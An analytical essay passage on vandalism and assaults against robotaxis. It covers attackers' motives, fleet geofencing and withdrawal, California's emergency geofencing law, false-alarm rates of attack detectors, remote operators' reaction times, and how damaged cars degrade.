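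hitchBOT was a talking robot that could not walk, so it relied on strangers for lifts. It had crossed Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before somebody decapitated it in Philadelphia. Nobody has established who did it, so the attacker's motive can only be guessed. The robot did no security work and replaced no workers, which makes a political explanation harder to support than for the K5.

In Los Angeles, people painted slogans against the immigration authorities on some of the cars, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* (Ticong, 2025). Their anger was evidently political, but the slogans were not about Waymo. In NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests*, Adam Millard-Ball, who devised the yielding game, called robotaxis a symbol of urban inequality and of the power of technology companies. Waymo believed that its cars simply "happened to be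 present". Both could be right, because a crowd may burn whatever is nearby and still prefer burning a robotaxi to an ordinary parked car.

The Birmingham paper places each attack in its urban setting and in the public debate around it. This context can make a political motive plausible, but it can't establish what a particular attacker was thinking, and three famous cases can't show how common such motives are. The attackers' own words would be better evidence of motive. For example, Fortune reported that Safe Street Rebel said in a video during the 2023 cone protests, "Hell no, we do not consent to this."

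*Rage against robots* offers a competing explanation, that some attackers are hostile to robots as a class, and proposes treating some attacks as hate crimes. That hostility may be why people attacked the K5. But if the Birmingham view is right and they attacked it because of what it was doing on that pavement, the charity could remove the grievance by changing the robot's job.

Robotaxi companies could address some grievances in the same way. Critics in San Francisco feared that Waymo's cameras were collecting footage for the police, and Los Angeles police had used its footage in investigations, according to Gazetteer SF. Waymo says it hands over footage only in response to a valid legal request. It could also publish how many requests it receives and how many it refuses. But Waymo cannot stop immigration raids, and a driver who fears losing his livelihood to robotaxis may not be satisfied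 unless they are removed.

Giving a machine a friendly face is probably not enough to prevent attacks. According to Billy Penn (2026), Lindsay Ouellette, who studied robot abuse for a doctorate at Temple University, found that making robots more humanlike did not protect them.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has emphasised punishment instead. She called vandalism a crime and said the company was working with police to pursue those responsible (O'Kane, 2025, *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*). A company can pursue vandals and still answer reasonable complaints, but nobody seems to have measured whether answering them reduces attacks.

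### How a fleet withdraws

A company first has to learn where trouble is likely. It can check event permits and protest announcements, talk to the police and watch for reports from its own cars. It then draws a geofence and decides how strict to make it. Under the mildest version, the company stops pick-ups and drop-offs inside the boundary. A stricter version also bars cars from driving through, and the strictest also requires cars already inside to leave.

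Some of those cars will have riders. A car just passing through can take another route, but a rider whose destination is inside the boundary may have to get out early. The company should choose a drop-off point well away from the crowd, or the rider may end up on foot near the people the cars are being kept away from.

Empty cars can wait in a depot, but gathering them there creates a new target. At $150,000 each, 100 cars are worth $15 million, so the depot needs guards and a fence.

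Waymo did much of this in June 2025, but too late for the cars that burned. President Trump ordered the National Guard into Los Angeles on Saturday 7 June, and the cars were set on fire on Sunday, so Waymo had at least a day's warning that the protests were serious. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025) reported that Waymo had guidance from the police when it withdrew from downtown, and 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* reported that it disabled the cars' ability to drive into the area.

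Waymo had paused service throughout Los Angeles by Friday 13 June 2025, the day before planned nationwide protests, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands car service suspension ahead of weekend protests in LA* (2025). In San Francisco, the company refused trips to or through parts of the Financial District, the Civic Center, South of Market and the Mission District.

A full suspension leaves no cars in service for attackers to burn. But no one can then know whether the cars would have been attacked, so a company can easily credit the suspension with preventing an attack that would never have happened.

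### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. Dozens of Waymos stalled in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Mission Local (2026) reported that some ran out of battery and that other stalled robotaxis blocked the tow trucks that came for them. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries.

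Waymo was only partly responsible for the July 4th traffic jam in San Francisco, and no attacker caused it. According to Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, a line of Waymo cars blocked a key connecting road, but far more people than expected had also come, many in their own cars. Uber told the city that at 9 p.m. two-thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or slower. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure measures how bad the traffic was, not who caused it. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed.

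On 16 July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin. His letter said self-driving cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and trapped the city's shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). He wanted companies to prove they could handle large crowds before deploying cars among them, and to share more information before, during and after major events.

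Lurie also asked for overrides that work. Police and firefighters are supposed to be able to use them to move a stranded car, but he cited reports that they "did not work as designed" that night, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He does not seem to have asked for a ban at major events, but Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, was pushing state regulators to consider one. The city has little power to impose its own ban because two state agencies regulate the cars.

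### Official orders to clear an area

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the gridlock. It allows emergency officials, including police, firefighters and dispatchers, to send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that specifies an area and how long cars must avoid it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out of the area.

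The statute gives the company two minutes to instruct its cars to leave but sets no deadline for them to be gone. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used stronger language when it announced the matching regulations on 28 April. Any car inside the zone "must exit", according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and a company whose cars violate the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended.

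The regulations themselves are closer to the statute. A draft from California DMV (2025) would have prohibited self-driving cars in the area until officials reopened it. After commenters objected that this went beyond the law, the DMV changed the definition in its *Order to Adopt* to an area that the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid. A company whose cars are stuck in traffic could therefore argue that it complied by sending the instruction.

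The law also fits planned events poorly. It defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action. A riot qualifies, but an advertised fireworks show or a peaceful march probably does not until something goes wrong, and by then the cars may be unable to move. However, the new regulations let the DMV restrict where a company operates when public safety requires it, so the state may already be able to keep robotaxis away from some events in advance.

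Officials also have to set up the system beforehand, because a company has 30 business days to give an agency the information it needs to start sending messages. If San Francisco had asked for that information on the day the law took effect, Waymo could have taken until mid-August to provide it.

### Whether the cars can leave in time

A crowd can surround a car before anyone has drawn a boundary to keep cars away. The law allows two minutes for the instruction alone, and people walking at 1.4 metres per second cover about 170 metres in that time.

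Suppose a company needs a time T to detect a crowd and get its last car out, and the crowd moves at speed v. The crowd could reach anything within a distance vT, so the geofence has to cover an area of about π(vT)². At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a T of five minutes gives a radius of 420 metres and an area of about 0.55 square kilometres. If T is 15 minutes, the radius is 1.26 kilometres and the area 5 square kilometres, or about 4% of San Francisco. Tripling the delay makes the closed area nine times as large, which also means more cars to clear.

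Cars that leave together can also cause a jam that traps them. A lane at a traffic light lets through roughly 15 cars a minute. If ordinary traffic already takes 12 of those places, 100 robotaxis leaving through two such lanes need about 17 minutes. Sam Gebler, the president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car in a long line can't determine how to proceed, the rest get stuck too.

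A power cut in December 2025 had caused a larger failure in the city, leaving more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Emergency staff once waited on hold for Waymo for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The new law requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

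For a planned event, a company can avoid most of these problems by turning cars away hours earlier and keeping enough charge in the remaining cars to last through a long queue. When a crowd forms without warning, the company can send the nearest cars out first and spread them over several exits. If the roads are already full, cars farther away should park legally and wait. These measures don't help a car that the crowd has already reached.

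### Rewarding attackers and cutting off districts

If people attack robotaxis to get them off the streets, withdrawing the cars gives the attackers what they want. If a company stopped service in a district after every egging, one person could decide where it operates.

Supporters can reply that a closure of a few hours, with a published end time, is a small reward for attackers. Someone who wants to burn a car on camera gains nothing from a street with no robotaxis. But someone who wants to harass riders may go to another district, so withdrawal would only move that problem.

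Keeping robotaxis out of an area also deprives its residents of a service. In June 2025, days after a large protest, Waymo was still refusing trips to parts of the Mission during quiet mornings, while Uber and Lyft still served them. NBC News reported that some people accused Waymo of "redlining" the historically working-class and Latino neighbourhood, using a term for denying home loans to mostly Black districts. Waymo called the restrictions temporary but published no map of them.

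Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, accepts that keeping robotaxis away from major events can work in the short term. But he told ABC7 San Francisco that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to get to the hospital.

A rough comparison of lost fares with expected damage can help show when a closure is excessive. If a district brings in $20,000 a day in fares and a burned car costs $175,000, closing the district for a day saves money when the expected loss is more than about 0.11 cars. Downtown Los Angeles clearly exceeded that threshold on 9 June, the day after at least five cars burned, but the Mission on a quiet Friday morning almost certainly did not. Danger to riders would justify closing sooner, and harm to people who depend on the service would justify waiting longer. Publishing the closure's boundary, reason and expected end would let residents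 challenge it if it outlasted its cause.

### Attacks that no geofence would have prevented

Withdrawing vehicles works best against arson. The fires in Chinatown and Los Angeles broke out at a Lunar New Year celebration and at protests already under way, so Waymo could have known about the crowds. But the burned cars were empty, and none of the 11 known attacks since 2024 on Waymos carrying riders is known to have happened at a planned event. An event geofence would therefore probably have protected property far more often than people.

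No permit or protest announcement would have warned Waymo about the man with the knife or Sherman Watson's attackers, who approached cars waiting at traffic lights. The man in Denver drives around looking for cars, so he could follow them if they were moved to another street.

Closing a few blocks to the machines after a first attack might stop some repeat attackers. The tyre slashings in the Tenderloin lasted long enough for the operator to have moved the remaining cars. The two attacks that prosecutors allege in South of Market on 29 July 2025 were only 26 minutes apart.

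Curfews make more sense for delivery robots than for robotaxis, because no rider is left stranded. If Uber had enforced its own closing time, the robot that someone kicked over in Philadelphia would probably not have been attacked.

A curfew for robotaxis would have much greater downsides. If attacks on riders in the Marina at night were ten times as common as the rough average of 2.7 per million trips, Waymo would have to cancel about 37,000 trips there to prevent one attack, and some of the people who lost their rides would drive home drunk instead.

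## Can a car or a remote operator recognise an attack in time?

Whether a car should stay or leave during an attack depends largely on whether it or its remote staff can tell an attacker from a harmless bystander. If they always could, they could drive riders away from attackers and hold still for everyone else. Without that ability, a car that is allowed to move near people will sometimes do so because a drunk leaned on the bonnet or a child ran up to look.

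The car or remote operator also has to recognise an attack early. A man breaking a window is plainly an attacker, but he is already touching the car, so the safest ways out may already be gone. Someone 10 metres away can reach the car in about seven seconds walking at 1.4 metres per second, or in two seconds running at 5 metres per second.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company provides 500,000 rides a week, a little more than Waymo did in January 2026. Somebody comes very close to the stopped car in 5,000 of those rides, and five of these encounters are attacks. The company's detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. These rates are assumptions.

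| | Encounters per week | Alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5 | 4.95 |
| Harmless people | 4,995 | 49.95 |
| Total | 5,000 | 54.9 |

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector classifies 99% of both attacks and harmless encounters correctly. Over 5,000 encounters, it will raise about 55 alarms, of which only about five, or 9%, will be real. Harmless encounters outnumber attacks by 999 to one, so misjudging just 1% of them produces about ten false alarms for every attack.

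Five attacks in 500,000 rides (10 per million) is also high, nearly four times the rough estimate of 2.7 per million based on news reports. At that lower rate, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real.

The detector could wrongly flag at most about one harmless person in 1,000 if half of its alarms are to be real, and one in 9,000 if nine in ten are to be real.

A detector also has many chances to be wrong about the same person. If it classifies a bystander once a second for a minute, and its errors are independent, it can be wrong no more than about once in 6,000 classifications if it is to flag at most 1% of harmless people. The requirement is somewhat looser in practice because real errors would tend to repeat. Software that mistakes an umbrella for a weapon will probably do so again a second later.

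Some harmless people behave much like attackers. In *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, Herger (2026) recalls videos from Cruise founder Kyle Vogt of people jumping in front of driverless cars to test them. For the first second or two, such a person looks just like someone who wants to trap the car.

### How sure a car has to be

A car should move only if p × S > q × H, where p is the chance that the attack is real, S is the expected harm of staying if it is, q is the chance that the moving car hits someone, and H is the harm of hitting them.

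This example counts one serious injury as one unit of harm and sets H to 1. S is 0.02, based on the earlier guess that a rider in Sherman Watson's position has a one in 50 chance of serious injury. After an alarm from the detector above, p is 0.09, so p × S is 0.0018. The car should then move only if its chance of hitting someone is below about one in 550.

That chance depends mostly on how the car leaves. The table uses guesses for q to give the lowest p that would justify each way of leaving. The last column is for a car that attackers have set on fire, where the rider's chance of serious injury is one in two.

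| Way of leaving | Assumed chance of hitting someone | Certainty needed in an attack like Watson's | Certainty needed in a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing along a clear path | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Creeping forward | 1 in 200 | 25% | 1% |
| Pushing through | 1 in 10 | Never justified | 20% |

When the path behind the car is clear, a 9% chance that an alarm is real is far more than enough to justify reversing. If the path were clear at every alarm and leaving always ended the danger, reversing at all 55 alarms each week would prevent about five serious injuries a year and cause about one every three and a half years. Pushing through at every alarm would cause five or six serious injuries a week.

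Reversing still requires some evidence of an attack. Only 0.1% of the people who come close are attackers, which is below the 0.5% threshold for reversing, so backing away from everybody would do more harm than good. But the detector could be very crude, because reversing would still be worthwhile if it flagged almost a fifth of harmless people.

Giving an attacker's injury less weight than a rider's, as some people would, makes little difference as long as most alarms are false, because the person in danger is usually not an attacker. If an attacker's injury counted for a tenth as much, H would fall only from 1 to about 0.92.

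### Reading intent from movement, sound and impacts

Software can predict some of what pedestrians will do. In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) filmed pedestrians from a car in Toronto and trained a model to judge whether they intended to cross. It was right 79% of the time. But a person who steps out to trap a car may move like one who steps out to cross, until they stop in front of it. Lingering is therefore a useful clue, though the car loses time by waiting for it.

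Other researchers have trained software to recognise violence that has already begun. For *RWF-2000*, Cheng, Cai and Li collected 2,000 five-second clips from real surveillance cameras, half of them violent, and their model was 87% accurate. If it were equally accurate on violent and non-violent clips, it would raise more than 600 false alarms a week in the example above, and about 0.7% of its alarms would be real. Such alarms would barely justify reversing along a clear path, and would not justify anything riskier. Later models have scored higher on the same clips.

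*Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) used 1,900 videos of real events, including vandalism, assault and arson. Given one moment from such an event and one from ordinary life, its model rated the first as more suspicious about 75% of the time. Most surveillance cameras look down on a scene from a fixed position, whereas an attacker may fill the view of a robotaxi's nearest camera or stand too close for his hands to be visible.

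Sound can help when the cameras' view is poor. *Reliable detection of audio events in highly noisy environments* (Foggia, Petkov and colleagues, 2015) describes software trained to pick out screams, gunshots and breaking glass. The tests used recordings of these sounds mixed with background noise, not real attacks. Breaking glass is strong evidence of an attack but comes late, and screams are weaker evidence because people also scream at fireworks.

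An impact sensor can detect a blow to the bodywork but not who struck it or why. Ordinary car alarms have the same weakness, and a football or a bicycle handlebar can hit a door as hard as a fist. Software can also detect a severe impact and still misclassify it, as happened in 2023 with the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman.

A covered lens is another possible sign of an attack. Choudhry and Das built a system that first decides whether an image shows an obstruction, then sorts the obstruction into one of five patterns. One pattern, a band across the bottom of the image, represents mud or dirt, but it cannot show whether an attacker smeared the mud on the lens or a passing lorry splashed it there. They simulated the patterns and did not test the system on footage of real attacks.

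Combining signs would work better than relying on one. The odds of an attack start at one to 999. A sign that is 99 times as common in attacks as in harmless encounters, like an alarm from the detector above, raises the chance of an attack to 9%. A second, independent sign that is ten times as common in attacks raises it to about 50%. But many signs are not independent, since a cheerful crowd can shout, thump on the roof and block the cameras all at once.

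Only one of these systems, a robot in a Japanese mall that learned to avoid abusive children, had to predict real abuse of itself in real time. A wrong prediction led to a detour at most, whereas a robotaxi's wrong prediction may make it drive towards somebody.

Robotaxi companies are in the best position to run a realistic test, because their cars have filmed real attacks along with millions of harmless encounters. A company could run its detector on all its stored footage and publish how many known attacks the detector caught and how many harmless people it flagged. Outsiders have trouble getting even one recording. According to Barmann, police could not seek a warrant for the footage of the attack on Watson unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

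Waymo notices some threats. *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company called the police in September 2026 after noticing two riders handling an assault rifle. It is much easier to recognise a rifle inside the cabin than to tell whether someone walking towards the car intends to attack it.

### Who is watching

On 17 February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer questions from the cars' software, usually within seconds, and do not watch the cars continuously. After answering, they return to a pool to wait for a question from another car.

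A remote operator will see an attack only if the car requests help or somebody raises the alarm. A car that has stopped for a man in the road may classify him as an ordinary pedestrian for some time before it requests help. A rider can often detect an attack better than the car, as long as he or she can reach the support button and is not too frightened to press it.

Waymo's event response team deals with collisions, the police and riders in difficulty. About half of all the agents work in the United States, including the whole event response team, so probably no more than 35 of the team's members are on duty at once.

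That should be enough on a normal day, because the detector's 55 alarms a week come to about eight a day. If a person reviewing them dismissed 95% of the false ones and confirmed 95% of the real ones, about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. By the thresholds above, that would justify the car creeping away from an attack like Watson's, or pushing slowly through a crowd that had set it on fire.

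A company could have a person review every close encounter instead of using the detector. Reviewing 5,000 encounters a week at 30 seconds each would take 42 hours, about one full-time job, although shifts would also have to cover nights. The reviewer would see one attack in every 1,000 scenes and might stop expecting any.

Emergencies that affect many cars at once are a bigger problem. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. If 70 agents had shared them equally and spent two minutes on each, the last car would have waited more than 40 minutes, so a rider under attack would have needed priority over the other cars.

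### What seven companies allow

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Six told him their staff cannot drive the vehicles, but Tesla's staff can. Most of the table comes from the companies' replies, which Markey's office published in one file beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). The remaining delays come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

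| Company | Remote driving | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | About 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No | Median of 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

All seven companies refused to reveal how often their staff step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how busy the staff are or how often their advice is wrong.

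The companies also differ in what their staff can see and hear. Motional's agents have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the cabin, so they could not hear a rider shouting that somebody had a knife. Zoox's staff get the same video and sound as the car's software. Tesla's staff can talk to riders who ask for help.

Tesla's staff have the widest powers. They can lock or unlock the doors, change the destination and move the car a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort they can take over the driving, but only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less when they begin. In its letter, Tesla presents this remote driving as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, and does not mention attacks.

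The reverse nudge could put a little distance between a rider and an attacker standing in front of the car. A car driven remotely at 10 mph, or about 4.5 metres per second, moves faster than a person walking but slightly slower than a man running.

Waymo has a tool for getting a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road. It moves the car forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, and as of February 2026 staff had used it only in training. An attacker could keep up with the car by walking, so the tool would be of little use for escaping even if Waymo's policy allowed it.

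Tesla's crash record shows that remote driving can go wrong even when nobody is attacking the car. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes:

- **Austin, July 2025:** a remote driver mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- **Austin, January 2026:** a remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- **Houston, May 2026:** a remote driver who was helping a car out of a dead-end road hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

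Both Austin cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports are unlikely to include interventions that went well. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, so three crashes could be a high rate or a low one. The remote drivers hit objects that could not move, whereas an attacker may deliberately move into the car's way.

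Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. Markey's office reports that federal crash investigators found a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had given assurances that their software would reject dangerous advice. The software may be better at rejecting advice that would make it hit something it can see than at detecting that the assistant has misread the scene, and misreading the scene is the more likely mistake in a confusing attack.

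### How long a person needs to understand the scene

Signal delay is the time a picture takes to reach the operator or a command takes to reach the car. It matters most in remote driving, where a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, according to research cited by Markey's office.

A remote operator also needs time to develop what psychologists call situation awareness, an understanding of what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Waymo told Markey that its agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the signal delay. That average covers tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, so it is not a reliable estimate of how long an agent would need to understand a violent scene.

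Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured part of this time in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes on a monitor for 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reproduce the cars' positions and speeds. Memory for positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

Studies of people inside automated cars give a similar range. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, published by the British government, reports response times of three to 20 seconds after a request to take over. Remote staff may need longer, because people in the car can feel it move and look around freely.

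*Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop* (Reisinger, 2025) tested 47 people in a remote-driving simulator. Giving them more time before they took over helped most when the traffic was complex, and adding sensor data to the video also helped. An attack in a crowded street is a very complex scene, so remote operators would probably benefit from extra time there too.

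Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, found that people understood a scene less well when they also had a rear-view feed. This is a problem for an operator under attack, because reversing is often the safest way out but requires knowing what is behind the car. In another experiment, Mutzenich found that people made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with a screen.

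Operators may also be busy when the alarm comes. One expert interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) emphasised that remote operation is profitable only if staff do other work while they wait. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) had 23 people handle up to four requests at once, but the requests involved roadworks, which do not get worse while the operator is looking at another car, as an attack might.

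All of these experiments used videos or simulated situations, and none involved an attack. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator study of signal delay, concludes that researchers still need to study remote operation in the real world.

Suppose a remote operator's screen opens the moment somebody starts towards a Waymo. The picture takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the operator takes seven to 12 seconds to understand it and two more to choose a response, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. The total is roughly nine to 14 seconds, of which transmission accounts for only 0.3 seconds. An attacker who started 10 metres away would reach the car before the command did, even at a walk.

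A remote operator is too slow to prevent most attacks from starting but can recognise one that lasts for minutes, as the attacks on Doug Fulop and Watson did. In both cases the Waymo car would not drive away, and Koopman's proposed crisis team would have had time to act.

A company could gain several seconds by having the car call an operator before it is sure of an attack, for instance when somebody runs at it or lingers beside it. Such a false alarm takes half a minute of an employee's time and puts nobody in danger. Meanwhile, the car's software could reverse the car if the path behind it was clear, and leave any riskier movement to the operator.

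California may soon collect better evidence on how quickly staff respond. A law adopted on 30 September 2026 requires companies to keep data on staffing and response times and give it to regulators, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Its stronger requirements for operator support begin in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1246*, would also have required enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that might run at once. If regulators published response times for attacks separately, riders could learn how long they would wait before a person looked at the scene.

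## What still works after sensors, tyres or battery are damaged

Even if a remote operator recognises an attack in time, the riders cannot escape in a car that can no longer sense its surroundings or move. Backing away, leaving a closed area and creeping to the kerb all need working sensors, wheels and power, but staying still does not. A damaged drone has to keep flying until it can land, whereas a damaged robotaxi can stop where it is, and makers have mostly designed robotaxis to do this.

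### Losing sight, wheels or signal

A robotaxi with one covered camera can usually still detect its surroundings. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views, according to Waymo (2024), and its older Jaguars have 29 cameras. Cleaning systems keep the lenses clear of rain, grime and ice, and the car relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is still limited, according to Waymo (2026). Engadget's *Waymo’s sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors ‘without compromising safety’* reports that the wipers can clear most dirt and moisture, but it is unclear how well they cope with vandalism.

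Lidar and radar can't fully replace a camera. They measure where objects are and how fast they move, but Choudhry and Das point out that cameras supply most of the information about what those objects are. A car that lost every camera facing a traffic light might avoid a pedestrian but be unable to detect whether the light was red.

Covering the roof unit is more serious because several sensors share it. A Waymo Jaguar would still have some view from its other sensors at the front, at the rear and on the front wings. Zoox's robotaxi instead has a sensor pod at each corner, according to the company's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), so covering one should block less of the view. It can also travel in either direction without turning round, which would help it back away from an attacker.

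According to Waymo's passenger safety plan, a car stops if it detects that someone has manipulated its external sensors, however much they can still detect. It stays stopped "until safe to proceed", and the system alerts rider support. Spare sensors can therefore keep a car moving through a muddy street, but they help riders much less during an attack. In 2024, Robert Moreno's car stayed at a green light after someone tried to cover its sensors, which is what this plan would require.

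Waymo could instead let the car drive slowly to a safer street if its remaining sensors could monitor enough of its surroundings. But someone who has just covered a sensor is probably standing beside it, in the car's new blind spot, so the car would need a second sensor with a clear view of that spot before it moved.

A cut tyre leaves a car's sensors working but limits how far it can travel. The car could probably roll a short distance at walking pace, as human drivers often do to reach the kerb. Waymo treats a flat tyre as a reason to interrupt the ride and send someone to help, and programs its cars to pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road. The cars have a spare steering motor, a second braking system and backup power, but all of these act through the same four tyres.

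Attackers are less likely to reach the computers. Waymo has described a secondary computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computers that share the work, either of which can take over from the other. This design is closer to fail-operational, although Waymo does not specify there whether the car would finish its trip. Zoox fits two main batteries. If one has a minor fault, the other powers everything, but a safety-critical fault in either makes the car shut down its whole high-voltage system, including the motors.

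Waymo's cars make all their driving decisions on board, so they can still steer and brake if they lose their network connection. But without a connection, a robotaxi's riders can't reach support staff, and remote staff can't advise the car or speak through it. Zoox's remote operators, for example, need a connection to play a message telling a "bad actor" to keep away because the car is recording.

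Tesla's robotaxis try to pull over at the nearest safe place if they have connectivity or hardware problems, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025). This is sensible in an ordinary outage, but during an attack it could leave riders stopped near the attacker with no remote help. They could still call 911 if their own phones worked.

### Repairing a damaged picture

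Software may be able to restore part of a camera's view without anyone touching the lens. Choudhry and Das tested this on 500 driving images, each with a clean version and a version in which a simulated obstruction hid part of the scene. They measured recall, the share of objects that detection software finds:

recall = objects found ÷ (objects found + objects missed)

Recall here is the share of objects detected in the clean image that the software also found in the damaged one. A recall of 1 means the software did as well as with a clean lens, though it may have missed objects in both images. Across the damaged images, it found 1,346 of 2,295 objects, and recall averaged 0.588 per image.

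| Treatment of the damaged image | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.588 |
| Hidden part copied from a matching clean image | 0.967 |
| The same, with the clean image 2 pixels out of line | 0.802 |
| The same, 20 pixels out of line | 0.595 |
| Hidden part copied from a mismatched clean image | 0.586 |
| Hidden part filled in by LaMa, a trained repair model | 0.667 |
| Hidden part filled in by Stable Diffusion, an image generator (400 images) | 0.339 |
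| Median filter, which smooths out specks | 0.214 |

Copying from a clean image repairs a damaged one very well if the two line up, but copying from a mismatched image is no better than making no repair. Even small misalignments, such as 20 pixels, matter. For a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view, 20 pixels is about one degree, and someone walking past five metres away moves that far in about a sixteenth of a second.

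Pasting part of an earlier image into the camera view works better when the car is stopped, because buildings and parked cars would still line up. But the earlier image would show the street before the attack, so it could hide someone who has since walked up to the car.

The image generator has a similar weakness because it can add objects that aren't there or replace a real person with plausible empty road. It also takes more than eight seconds per image. Choudhry and Das built an automatic system that used the median filter for scattered specks and the generator for larger obstructions. When the system passed every repaired image to the detector, recall fell to 0.304, about half the recall on the unrepaired images.

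They then added a check that accepted a repaired image only if it was structurally similar to the clean image and the software detected at least as many real objects in it as before the repair, with no more false detections. The check accepted about a quarter of the repairs, and recall rose to 0.608, only slightly better than with no repair. Recall could not have fallen below the no-repair level, because the check rejected any repair that lowered it.

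The check needs a clean image of the current scene to determine which objects are real, and a car with a covered lens doesn't have one. The researchers suggest comparing successive frames or using other sensors instead, but leave this for future work.

The study tested object detection in single images, without route planning or braking, so it does not show that a car could keep driving. It also simulated the damage, and real paint or mud has different textures and edges. In a smaller test with 75 obstruction shapes taken from real windscreens, recall was 0.790 before any repair, so the loss depends heavily on what covers the lens and where.

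The recall of 0.588 may overstate how much a robotaxi would miss, because its other cameras and lidar could find some of the missed objects. Taking more pictures with the same camera would help less, because an obstruction on the lens hides the same part of the view every time. The chance of finding an object in at least one of five images would therefore be lower than the roughly 99% expected if each miss were independent (1 − 0.412⁵). Overlapping cameras are a more promising remedy than image repair, and the researchers also consider them a more realistic way to recover the missing view.

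### Stopping with nothing broken

A car with working sensors can still fail to move. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, tested planners, the part of the software that decides whether to drive, wait or change lanes. They found nine flaws in three planners from two open-source driving systems. Harmless objects or vehicles could trigger all nine, and seven could make the car stop permanently.

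In one video, a Waymo was stuck for more than ten minutes even though nothing blocked the road. The car sent two requests for remote help, which made the problem worse, and Waymo eventually had to send a roadside team.

A later study, *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), reported that two coordinated pedestrians made a simulated car stop in up to half of the runs, while one pedestrian alone never did. Neither study tested a commercial robotaxi, so the results can't show how often a Waymo or a Zoox would stop. They suggest that companies should test escape manoeuvres with harmless clutter around the car, because otherwise the car may fail to leave along a clear path.

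### When a car burns

The main battery of a Waymo Jaguar lies along the bottom of the car in a sealed metal case, and a fire is very unlikely to start inside it, according to Waymo's emergency guide. But a cabin fire can heat the battery cells through the case. If they get hot enough, they begin to react and produce their own heat, which sets off neighbouring cells in a process called thermal runaway. A firework thrown into a cabin, as in Chinatown in 2024, could therefore cause a battery fire.

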